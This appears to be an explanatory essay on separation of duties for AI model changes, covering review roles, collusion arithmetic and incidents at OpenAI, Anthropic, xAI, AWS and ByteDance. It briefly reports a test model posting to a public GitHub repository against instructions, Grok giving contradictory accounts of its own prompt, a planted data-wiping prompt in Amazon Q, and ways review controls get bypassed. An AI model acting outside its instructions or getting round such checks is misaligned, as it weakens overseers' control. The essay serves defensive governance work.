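# Separation of duties in changing and deploying AI models: authors, reviewers, signers, deployers and emergency operators

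## How a change reaches a deployed AI model

Separation of duties requires different parties to perform the steps of a sensitive operation, so that none of them can complete it alone, as with a vault that opens only when two people use separate keys. For a company that runs an AI model, the sensitive operation is changing the model while people are using it, which happens more often than most users notice. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

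Five parties take part in changing a deployed AI model. The author proposes the change and produces the files. The reviewer examines the proposal and accepts or rejects it. The signer, often an automated service, uses a cryptographic key to attest that these exact files passed the required steps. The deployer puts the files into service. The emergency, or break-glass, operator may bypass the normal controls in an emergency, but doing so triggers an alarm and a later review.

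### What can change

A new version of a model usually means new weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that the model uses to compute each answer. The weights depend on the training data and the rules for scoring answers. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of GPT-4o's training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. For the update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made several other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

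An operator can also change what users get without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt, which is text placed ahead of every conversation. The model computes each answer from its weights and all the text in front of it, so one line in the system prompt can affect every answer to every user. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a line. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more, and set a tighter limit for the text between steps. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained of worse answers, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations (standard tests of what a model can do), and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

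A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest, and the repair of GPT-4o is better evidence that a prompt edit can matter as much as new weights. Late on a Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to offset much of the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not report how well the edit worked, but it relied on the edit to counteract a round of training. In 2025, prompt edits also changed the public behaviour of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

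A company can also change a model's safety filters. These are often classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer of them, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company also chooses how much a filter blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were very probably harmless. It accepted those false positives (harmless requests blocked) to reduce false negatives (dangerous requests missed). In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with a narrower scope. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system then handed about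 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company before making this change, but users would have seen much the same drop in refusals if one careless employee had made it alone.

That leaves configuration, meaning the defaults and switches around the model, and serving code, the software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays, then reversed the decision a month later because users found the product less intelligent. Earlier, in August 2025, a routing bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025)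 attributes the whole decline in quality to infrastructure bugs and concedes that the company's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting.

### From proposal to production

Engineers keep most of these things, or the instructions for producing them, as files in a repository. *Source*, part of the public specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), defines a repository as a self-contained unit that holds a set of files and their revision history. Git, a common system for managing repositories, identifies each revision by a hash, which is a short value that a program computes from the content. Changing any byte of the content changes the hash. A branch is a named line of development, and the branch called "main" commonly holds what the company intends to run.

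An author who wants to add a line to the system prompt edits it on a separate branch and opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for checks and approval before anyone merges it into main. If main is a protected branch, the hosting software enforces these conditions. According to *About protected branches*, a manual page from the code-hosting service GitHub, a repository's administrators can require a set number of approvals and passing automated tests, which run the changed system and compare the results with the expected ones. Administrators can also have GitHub cancel an approval when somebody later alters the pull request, since the reviewer approved a different text.

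After the merge, a build service turns the files into the artefact, the exact file or bundle that will run. The signer digitally signs the artefact's hash, and the deployer moves the artefact into the production environment, the servers that answer real users. Careful deployers release changes in stages. Anthropic sends changes to small "canary" groups first. OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

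This routine comes from ordinary software. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called producing and deploying a model "almost identical" to building and deploying software. That seems right for the custody of files, because a weights file has a hash like any other file and a signer can sign it. The comparison is weaker for review. A reviewer can read an added line in a system prompt, and SLSA requires hosting systems to display plain-text changes in readable form. For other files it only recommends an aid to understanding, such as a display of provenance, the verifiable record of how, from what and by whom an artefact was produced. No reviewer can detect flattery by comparing two weights files, so reviewers have to test the model and talk to it. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o. The evaluations and the A/B test looked good, and the company launched the model although some expert testers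 said it "felt" slightly off.

### People, accounts and keys

A repository grants permissions to principals, the identities that a system recognises, but cannot verify which person is using one. One person may hold two accounts, and a whole team may share one. A key or access token is a secret string of characters that gives anyone who presents it the permissions attached to it. GitHub lets an organisation give users, teams or apps the right to push changes to a protected branch, so a principal may be a program. Test results also come from principals. Any person or program with write permission can set a test's result, unless the administrators name the one app whose results count.

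A rule requiring two approvals offers little protection if one person controls both approving accounts. An earlier version of SLSA therefore called authentication strong only if it "maps back to a specific person" and resists account and credential theft, for instance by requiring a physical security key as well as a password.

### Four sources of harm

Honest error is the most ordinary way for a faulty change to reach a deployed model. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped code that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the code kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

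A malicious insider has legitimate access, intends harm, and may know which tests a change must pass. Tests that catch accidental mistakes can do very little to stop someone who has read them and written a harmful change to pass.

Stolen or misused credentials can give an outsider the same access as an insider. In July 2025 an attacker added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the intrusion to an access token with broader permissions than its task needed, a failure of least privilege. The token let the attacker commit code to the repository, and the code went automatically into a release. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), a person claiming responsibility said that they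 had opened a pull request on 13 July and then received administrator credentials; the official release followed on 17 July. The malicious code was reportedly a prompt telling the assistant to wipe data. The release process did not stop it, but a syntax error by the attacker kept it from running, which protected customers. AWS withdrew the version and published its hash so that anyone can identify a copy.

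An AI agent may also act outside its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model being tested internally was told to post its results only to Slack but opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository. Agents often work under a person's account or a service's key, so an action that nobody asked for can appear in the log as the work of an authorised person or service.

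### What high assurance adds

A review rule that colleagues follow out of habit will catch some honest errors. For high assurance, the rule must also hold against a determined insider who knows how it works, and an outsider must be able to check that it held. Many ordinary set-ups fail the first requirement. On GitHub, for example, branch protection restrictions do not apply to administrators by default, so a company can truthfully say that its main branch requires two approvals while some of its staff can merge with none.

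SLSA (2025) defines four levels for source code, called the Source Track, and put them out for public comment in November 2025 as part of version 1.2. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds an unbroken history and provenance for every revision, recorded at the time of the change. At level 3, the hosting system enforces the organisation's stated controls and issues evidence that a verifier can examine. Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to the final form of every change on a protected branch. Controls must also be continuous, so if one lapses, the organisation must restart its record for that control from a new revision.

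In 2023, Anthropic proposed wider controls for every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys the most capable models. Under the proposal, no one has standing access to production-critical environments. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for it, for a limited time, and gives a business reason. Anthropic said it was implementing such controls, but outsiders need evidence of the kind SLSA describes before relying on the company's own statement.

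### An invented release

The running example is an invented company that operates a chat assistant and is preparing a release with three parts. The first is a new weights file, trained to answer questions about medicines better. The second is a system prompt with one line added to make answers shorter. The third is a lower blocking threshold on the misuse filter, which scores each request from 0 to 1 for how clearly safe it looks and blocks anything that scores below the threshold. The company lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, so the filter will block fewer harmless requests but may let more harmful ones through.

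| Role | May do | May not do | Leaves as a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Train the weights, edit the prompt and threshold, open the pull request | Approve the release, or alter it after approval | The pull request, with reasons and training recipe |
| Reviewer | Read the two edits, study the evaluations of the weights, accept or reject | Add an edit and approve it alone | A decision tied to one exact revision |
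| Signer | Attest that the bundle with this hash passed review and tests | Change the bundle, or sign one without approval | A signature on the hash |
| Deployer | Put the signed bundle into production in stages, and withdraw it | Deploy unsigned or altered files | A log of which hash ran where and when |
| Break-glass operator | Bypass the controls in an emergency, for instance to restore the old threshold | Use this access for routine work, or silence the alarm | The alarm, a log of each action, a later review |

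The reviewer in the example has to examine the new weights, prompt and filter threshold together, and the signer has to sign the hash of the whole bundle, because the parts affect one another. The new weights make the assistant more useful to someone asking about dangerous doses, and the new threshold lets more of those requests through. Testing the new weights with the old threshold, or the new threshold with the old weights, does not test that combination. Nor does a process that spends weeks evaluating the weights, glances at the prompt and skips the threshold. Both companies' accounts point to this kind of failure: OpenAI suspected a combination of adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, and Anthropic found that its length limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes.

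## What separation of duties means, and when a second party lowers the risk

In the example release, the author is not allowed to approve the bundle of weights, prompt and threshold. Banks and armed forces had such rules long before computers, sometimes called the "two-man rule". Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they called it separation of privilege. They credited Roger Needham with observing that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one.

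*Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints, for a university course, the argument for locks that need two keys. Once the mechanism is locked, separate people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. From then on, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. The two examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

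Two keys make separation of duties possible but do not guarantee it, since one person may hold both. The principle is also broader than separation of duties, because it covers any system that requires two or more conditions for access. A password and a physical device held by the same employee would count.

### From keys to people

Clark and Wilson's 1987 integrity model was meant to protect commercial records from fraud and error. It relied on two mechanisms. "Well-formed transactions" keep the data inside the computer consistent with itself, and separation of duties is meant to keep that data consistent with the world. A computer cannot check its inventory records against the boxes in a warehouse, so Clark and Wilson split each operation into parts and gave each part to a different person.

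*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, gives the example of a company buying goods. Employees order the goods and record the order, check the invoice against the order, confirm that the goods arrived and match the invoice, and authorise the payment. If different employees place the order and confirm delivery, someone who invents an order needs a colleague to falsely confirm that the goods arrived.

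The same gap exists in a model release. A program can verify consistency inside the computer, such as whether the file in production has the hash that the signer signed. But someone other than the author has to check whether the evaluation report attached to the new weights fairly describes how the assistant will treat a frightened person asking about an overdose, because no program can verify that.

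Clark and Wilson also said that whoever certifies a program for altering the records must not run it. But Simon and Zurko (1997) point out in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that the model did not store the certifier's identity. A security administrator had to remember who had certified what and enforce the rule by hand.

Many organisations now encounter separation of duties as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control's text, as given in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST leaves the duties blank for the organisation to fill in, so a company that never lists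 system-prompt edits could satisfy AC-5 and still let one person deploy them alone.

NIST advises that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. It also warns that a violation can span several systems, so an organisation should consider all of them together, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* sets out. Suppose an engineer called Maya wrote the invented release. The repository stops her from approving her own pull request, but the serving platform, which has its own accounts, lets her upload a file directly. Both systems enforce their own rules correctly, but Maya can still put a change into production alone.

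### Static, dynamic and per-object separation

Access-control researchers usually express these rules through roles. A role is a named set of permissions, which an administrator grants by assigning people to the role. The question is then how to keep the author and reviewer roles apart.

Under static separation, nobody may ever hold both roles. Maya is an author, so she cannot approve her own release or anyone else's. An administrator can check this by comparing two lists of names. But Simon and Zurko consider static separation unrealistic, because people in working organisations often have good reasons to act in both roles. The invented company would have this problem immediately, because the people best able to review new medical weights are the ones who train them, and each would have to give up one of the two jobs.

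Static separation can also fail when someone changes roles. Li and colleagues describe Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at the same time. Maya could do the same by opening her pull request on Monday, transferring to the review team on Tuesday and approving the release on Wednesday. To prevent this, the company must either close her open pull requests when she changes jobs or keep a history of who did what on each one.

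Simple dynamic separation lets Maya belong to both roles but not use both in the same session. She can still approve her own pull request by opening it as an author, logging out, and logging back in as a reviewer. Li and colleagues argue persuasively that such a rule does not enforce separation of duties at all. Each session has only one user, so a task that needs two people always takes several sessions, and a restriction within each session cannot prevent one person from completing them all. The rule does limit what a mistaken command or a hijacked session can do, but that is the purpose of least privilege, not separation of duties.

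The term "dynamic separation of duty" can mislead a buyer. Li and colleagues reserve it for systems that keep a history of each task, while the American standard for role-based access control uses nearly the same term for the one-session rule. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise the feature while offering only the one-session rule, which Maya gets around by logging out.

Per-object separation applies to each change individually. Maya may hold both roles, even at the same time, but she may not approve something she wrote. She reviews her colleague Tom's filter changes, and he reviews her weights. This suits the invented company much better than static separation, but it requires a reliable history of every change.

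Depending on its wording, the rule can be too strict or too loose. Simon and Zurko describe a strict version that bars users from acting on an object they have acted on before. Read literally, this would prevent Maya from fixing a typo that Tom had found in her pull request. They prefer history-based separation, which lets a person act on the same object repeatedly but not perform all the actions of a task on it. This is too loose for a release. If the task is the whole process of getting a change into production, Maya could write, approve and sign her own release as long as somebody else deployed it.

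Li and colleagues have a notation that helps. They write a policy as ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, which means that no group of fewer than k people may hold all n permissions between them. In the purchasing example, they require at least three people for the four steps together and, as a separate policy, at least two people for ordering and paying. The invented company could write:

- ssod⟨{propose, approve, sign, deploy}, 3⟩
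- ssod⟨{propose, approve}, 2⟩

The upper line alone would let Maya propose and approve the release while two colleagues signed and deployed it, but the lower line forbids that. These policies count the permissions people hold, but a system that records history can apply the same counts to what people did on one change.

A company then has to check that its roles enforce the policy. Li and colleagues point out that making two roles mutually exclusive is only a means to that end. If an administrator later adds the "approve" permission to the author role, the exclusion still holds because nobody belongs to both roles, but every author can approve their own work. They prove that deciding whether a set of exclusions enforces a policy is coNP-complete, even in about the simplest case, so computer scientists know no method that is fast for every arrangement of roles. But a program can check the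 two-person line above by going through the staff one at a time to see whether anybody holds both permissions. The work grows steeply only with k, the number of people the policy requires.

The company must also decide what counts as one object. Suppose Maya changes the threshold in one pull request, Tom changes the prompt in another, and each approves the other's. Neither has approved their own pull request, but both wrote part of the bundle, and nobody else has examined how its parts work together. If the company treats the whole bundle as the object, neither may approve it. Simon and Zurko allow for this by applying their history rule to a "collection of targets" as well as to a single target.

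The history also has to identify the person who acted, not just the account. Simon and Zurko propose grouping all the accounts that belong to the same person.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies per-object separation to a store of documents that AI agents consult. Some of these documents are prompt templates or descriptions of how an agent should behave, so publishing a bad one can change an agent's answers much as a bad system prompt can. In the store's "governed" mode, authors may not publish their own versions, even if they hold the reviewer role. The software enforces this at the interface that changes a document's status, so switching to a different client program does not bypass the rule.

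The software approves each new document automatically unless an organisation switches on governed mode. Sulpovar and colleagues' threat model also excludes reviewers who approve misinformation and impostors who use an authorised person's identity. The rule therefore guarantees that two identities took part, but not that two people did or that either of them read the document carefully.

### Controls that resemble it

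Least privilege, in the wording that Levchenko reprints, means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary for the job. Suppose that the invented company makes Maya solely responsible for the system prompt. She can edit it, approve the edit and deploy it, and she has no other permissions. Her job as the company has defined it requires all three permissions, so the company satisfies least privilege, but it has no separation of duties because it gave the whole job to one person.

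Two-party authorisation covers a single request. NIST's control AC-3(2), which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, requires two authorised people to approve certain privileged commands before they run. Suppose Maya asks for an hour of access to the production servers and gives a business reason, as in the scheme Anthropic proposed in 2023, and Tom approves. During that hour she writes a new system prompt and puts it into service. Two people authorised the access, but Maya took the prompt from proposal to production alone, and Tom never saw it. To close this gap, the company must require Tom to approve the change itself.

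Layered defences put several barriers in a row, so that harm has to get past all of them. They protect against an insider only when somebody else controls at least some of the layers. The invented company might run automated evaluations, release to a small group of users first, filter dangerous requests and monitor complaints. An honest mistake by Maya would have to get past every layer. But if she can write, approve and deploy changes alone, including changes to the evaluations and the filter threshold, a malicious Maya could disable those protections before deploying a harmful change.

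### Why a second party should help

The argument for involving a second party has three premises: each party can fail, a bad change passes only if all of them fail, and their failures are largely independent, so the reviewer will usually catch what the author missed.

It is uncontroversial that people fail. Whether a bad change must get past everyone depends on how the company has built its process, and a company can let changes bypass a check without noticing. GitHub's default exemption for administrators allows this, and so does an approval that stays valid after the author has altered the files. Most of the benefit of a second party depends on independence, which is much harder to inspect.

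Suppose that a release contains a fault. The author, checking their own work, misses it with probability p, and the reviewer misses it with the same probability. If the two misses have nothing to do with each other, the probability that both occur is p × p. If they are related, the probability is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1−p)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the two people always succeed or fail together. The term p(1−p) is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and multiplying it by ρ gives the amount by which the joint risk exceeds p². For p = 0.3 the formula gives:

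| Correlation ρ | Probability that both miss the fault | Probability that the reviewer misses it, if the author did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

An author working alone lets through 30 faulty releases in every 100. Adding an independent reviewer cuts that to 9. If the author's and reviewer's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is between 19 and 20. If the correlation is 1, it stays at 30 and the reviewer only adds delay.

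Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose that half of all faults are easy and each person misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each person misses 50%. Each person then misses 30% overall. If they check separately, both miss an easy fault 1% of the time and a hard one 25% of the time, which averages 13%. That is above the 9% expected if their misses were uncorrelated, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. Anthropic's bug that kept clearing Claude's reasoning looks like a hard fault, since it got past several human and automated reviews.

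People also share evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder promised protection against any single deception. But if Maya and Tom both rely on the same misleading evaluation report, one deception is enough to fool them both. The expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o drew on their own conversations with the model, and separate evidence of that kind is how a company gets a low correlation. (OpenAI launched anyway, so a second opinion also needs the power to stop a release.)

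Adding more reviewers lowers the risk less than one might hope. In a simple model, everybody sees the same evidence and reaches the same verdict in a fraction ρ of cases, and they judge independently in the rest. The probability that n people all miss the fault is then ρp + (1−ρ)pⁿ, which for two people is the same as the formula above. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, a third reviewer lowers the risk from 0.195 to about 0.164, and no number of further reviewers can bring it below 0.15. Keeping two people but halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers the risk to 0.1425. Real reviews will not follow this model exactly, but it suggests that a company should give the reviewer separate evidence before adding more reviewers.

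Correlation can even be negative. If Maya knows medicine but tends to overlook misuse, and Tom specialises in misuse, he will be most alert where she is weakest. At ρ = −0.2, the joint risk falls to 0.048, about half the risk with two checkers whose errors are uncorrelated.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same when a second person joins. But Maya might check less carefully because Tom will look at the release afterwards, and Tom might check less carefully because Maya is good at her job. If each of them missed 55% of faults instead of 30%, the joint risk would be about 30% even if their misses were completely independent, which is no better than one careful person checking alone.

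### When the author is malicious

A malicious author knows about the fault and wants it to pass, so their own check is worth nothing. Protection comes from the reviewer and from the author's fear of getting caught. Simon and Zurko emphasise this fear. Fraud is easy and tempting when one person can both create and approve a purchase order. Requiring a second person means that fraud takes a conspiracy, which is much more likely to be discovered.

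The Missouri Office of Administration's guideline *CC Separation of Duties* explicitly states the assumption behind separation of duties, which is that malicious collusion between authorised people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. This is generally plausible, but the likelihood of collusion depends heavily on who picks the reviewer.

Suppose that two people in a company of 50 are corrupt and working together, that one of them writes a malicious change, and that anyone else in the company can review it. If software picks the reviewer at random from the other 49 people, it picks the accomplice 1 time in 49, or about 2% of the time. If the author picks the reviewer, the reviewer can be the accomplice every time. In both cases, the log shows that two different people handled the change.

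Varying who performs or authorises an operation is an old remedy for collusion. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing these people at random, so that conspirators could succeed only by luck. Simon and Zurko describe a commercial security device that Nash and Poland studied. Its users divided their authorising officers into two groups and appointed one or two from each group every day. Every transaction needed authorisation from both groups. NIST likewise suggests rotating dual authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

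Choosing reviewers at random protects less when few people are eligible. If only five people understand the misuse filter well enough to review it, and both the author and the accomplice are among them, the accomplice will be chosen 1 time in 4. Adding people who don't understand the filter would make collusion rarer, but honest reviews would be worse on average. The company must also prevent repeated draws. Even with 49 eligible reviewers, an author who can quietly withdraw a pull request and get a new reviewer has an even chance of reaching the accomplice within 34 attempts.

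That last drawback is serious. Suppose an honest reviewer misses the malicious change 30% of the time, the same rate as before, although a clever author may well hide it better. If the reviewer is assigned at random from 49 people, the change passes about 31% of the time. The accomplice accounts for 2 of those percentage points, and honest reviewers who miss the change account for the other 29. Once the author can no longer choose the reviewer, the risk depends mainly on how well honest reviewers find faults.

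### What dice experiments show about partners

The Missouri guideline rests on the idea that dishonesty is rarer when it requires more than one person. In 2015, the psychologists Weisel and Shalvi published an experiment that tested a version of that idea. Two players each rolled a die in private. Player A reported a number, and Player B learned that number before reporting one. They earned money only if the numbers matched. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, each pair played 20 rounds, and a computer then picked one round for payment. If both players had reported a 5 in that round, for example, each received 5 euros.

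Nobody could inspect the dice, but two honest players should match on average in one round out of six, or between three and four times in 20 rounds. According to *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, the pairs reported significantly more doubles than that, and more than people reported when they rolled alone. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the condition in which both players gain from a match and found the same pattern, but a smaller effect.

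The payments depended more on Player B's honesty than on Player A's. Two honest players earn an average of about 0.58 euros each from the round that counts. If Player A is honest and Player B copies the number, the average is 3.50 euros. If Player A lies by always reporting a 6 while Player B stays honest, it is only 1 euro. Player B is in roughly the reviewer's position, acting second, knowing what the first person claimed, and deciding whether the claim pays off. The two players don't need to agree to cheat, because Player B can just copy the number.

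Children seem to behave similarly. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, paired children went behind a barrier five times and rolled five dice each time. Each die had a star on one of its six sides, so an honest child would report about four stars in 25 rolls. The researchers conclude that children are more likely to cheat when they benefit together than when they win stickers only for themselves.

*Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* discusses a recent account of why a partner would make people less honest, in which the wish to be honest competes with the wish to build a reciprocal relationship with somebody else. It also argues that in many situations, calculations of gain and risk do not explain corrupt behaviour. If that is right, it weakens Simon and Zurko's argument from deterrence, because a reviewer who approves a bad change as a favour to a friend may never have weighed the chance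 of getting caught.

The effect of incentives carries over to a model release, at least in part. If Maya and Tom both receive a bonus when the release ships on Friday, their employer has roughly copied the experiment's payment rule and should expect Tom's approval to be worth less. The employer can avoid this by choosing a reviewer who gains nothing from the launch. The order of events matters here too. Tom will find it easier to agree with a favourable report if he reads it before forming his own view, so he could test the model first and read Maya's results afterwards.

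The size of the effect does not carry over to software companies. The players had no duty to check each other, and the stakes were a few euros. Most importantly, they could not see each other's dice, whereas a reviewer can usually see what he is approving. Tom can read the new line in the system prompt, and a log will connect his name to the decision if something goes wrong later. These experiments therefore don't give a software company a value of ρ to use in the formula. But they show that the correlation between two people's dishonesty depends on how an organisation pays them and what it lets them see, and that adding a second person can make matters worse.

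A reviewer of model weights who sees only the author's summary of the evaluations is in a similar position to Player B, who sees the reported number but not the die. The reviewer can check the results directly by rerunning the evaluations on the exact file that will go into production, identified by its hash.

An AI agent reviewing a change isn't paid and may have no friendships to protect, so there is little reason to assume that its failures will have the same causes as a human reviewer's. The formula still applies, because ρ measures how often two parties fail together, whatever the cause, and two similar models may well overlook the same faults.

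## Authors and reviewers

The formula for two people missing the same fault helps a company only if a second person checks the change. According to xAI, an employee changed Grok's system prompt in 2025 without asking anybody. Less than three months later, someone bypassed the company's review process and changed the prompt again. Users noticed both changes before xAI said anything in public.

### Two unreviewed edits to Grok

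In February, people on the social network X asked Grok who spread the most misinformation there, and asked to see its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had pushed the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

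Users found the line only after it had gone into service, though Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". He had a point about openness. Windows Central quotes him as saying that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do, and the line might have lasted much longer if xAI had hidden it. But a reviewer could easily have caught it before release, because it was a single English sentence that protected the company's owner from criticism. xAI also blamed the employee's grasp of its culture, which is not reassuring, because a control that depends on employees having absorbed the culture will fail with new ones.

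A worse edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody modified the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. Grok then began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of the questions it answered this way, including one about a baseball player's salary and another about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

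xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Unlike Babuschkin in February, the company said that it had an existing review process for prompt changes and that someone had circumvented it. It did not name the person, publish the altered wording or explain how they had done it.

The right fix depends on how they did it. An administrator may have used an exemption from the review rule, in which case xAI should remove the exemption. Someone may have edited the live prompt directly on a serving platform that the repository's rule did not cover. Or a colleague may have approved the edit without reading it, in which case no change to permissions would have helped.

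Grok's own explanations contradicted one another. Nolan and Smith reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (2025) that Grok told some users its creators at xAI had instructed it. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, and later it blamed "some rogue employee". These answers are close to worthless as evidence. A chatbot may be able to repeat its prompt, but only xAI's own log of changes could show who wrote the prompt and who approved it.

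### What became of xAI's remedies

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Of these, only the added checks could stop a bad edit from reaching users. Publication and monitoring can shorten the time it stays in service.

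xAI published the prompts at once, so outsiders could read instructions the company endorsed. Newsday quoted one: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The same week, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that instructions to distrust mainstream narratives might have caused this, though xAI did not confirm it.

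Publication failed its first serious test in July. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added obsolete instructions. The bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told the bot to speak bluntly and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

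That line does not appear in xAI's published prompt history, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI updated the public repository by hand, so even someone who read every published change could not have caught it. Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

Over the holiday weekend before the incident, xAI had added a similar instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek. Readers of the repository could see the instruction, but it still went into service because the public can only comment on a prompt, not withhold approval.

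xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, so the incident does not show that the promised checks on employees had failed. A reviewer may well have approved the update. But somebody who reads a few lines of code may not realise that they will bring back a page of old instructions.

xAI's later record of publishing its prompts is mixed. In mid-July it adjusted Grok's prompts again and shared the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025). In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts and found no such openness about frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But in September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated the prompt repository on 18 November 2025, although it had released new versions of Grok since. It seems more likely that xAI stopped publishing the changes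 than that the prompts stayed the same for ten months.

Even an up-to-date repository would leave a lot out. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that the company was using other means, such as further training. A copy of a prompt also does not show who approved the original, so outsiders cannot tell from the repository whether xAI ever built the checks it promised.

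### An intern and his colleagues' training runs

Interference with training is harder to see than a prompt edit, which leaves text that someone can read afterwards. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for allegedly tampering with code in an internal model-training project that June and July. TechNode (2024) reports that the company demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. It alleged that he acted because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance had dismissed him in August.

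Insurance Journal (2024) describes the accusation as one of deliberately sabotaging the team's training tasks. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. Chen reported rumours on Chinese social media of significant damage to ByteDance's large language model, but the company said the interference had affected a research project and not its official projects or business.

If the allegation is true, one intern could alter what his colleagues' training jobs did, and keep doing so into a second month. Yicai Global reported in December 2024 that his first-author paper on image generation had won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A company that hires talented people should expect that a malicious one will know how to make sabotage look like an ordinary failed experiment.

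Research groups have a decent reason to grant broad access. A researcher may change an experiment several times a day and would get little done if a colleague had to approve each change. A company can let people change their own experiments freely but require a second person to approve changes to shared code or to anyone else's jobs. It should apply the stricter rule to every training run that may lead to a release, because a fault in the run's code can end up in the weights.

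### What makes a review valid

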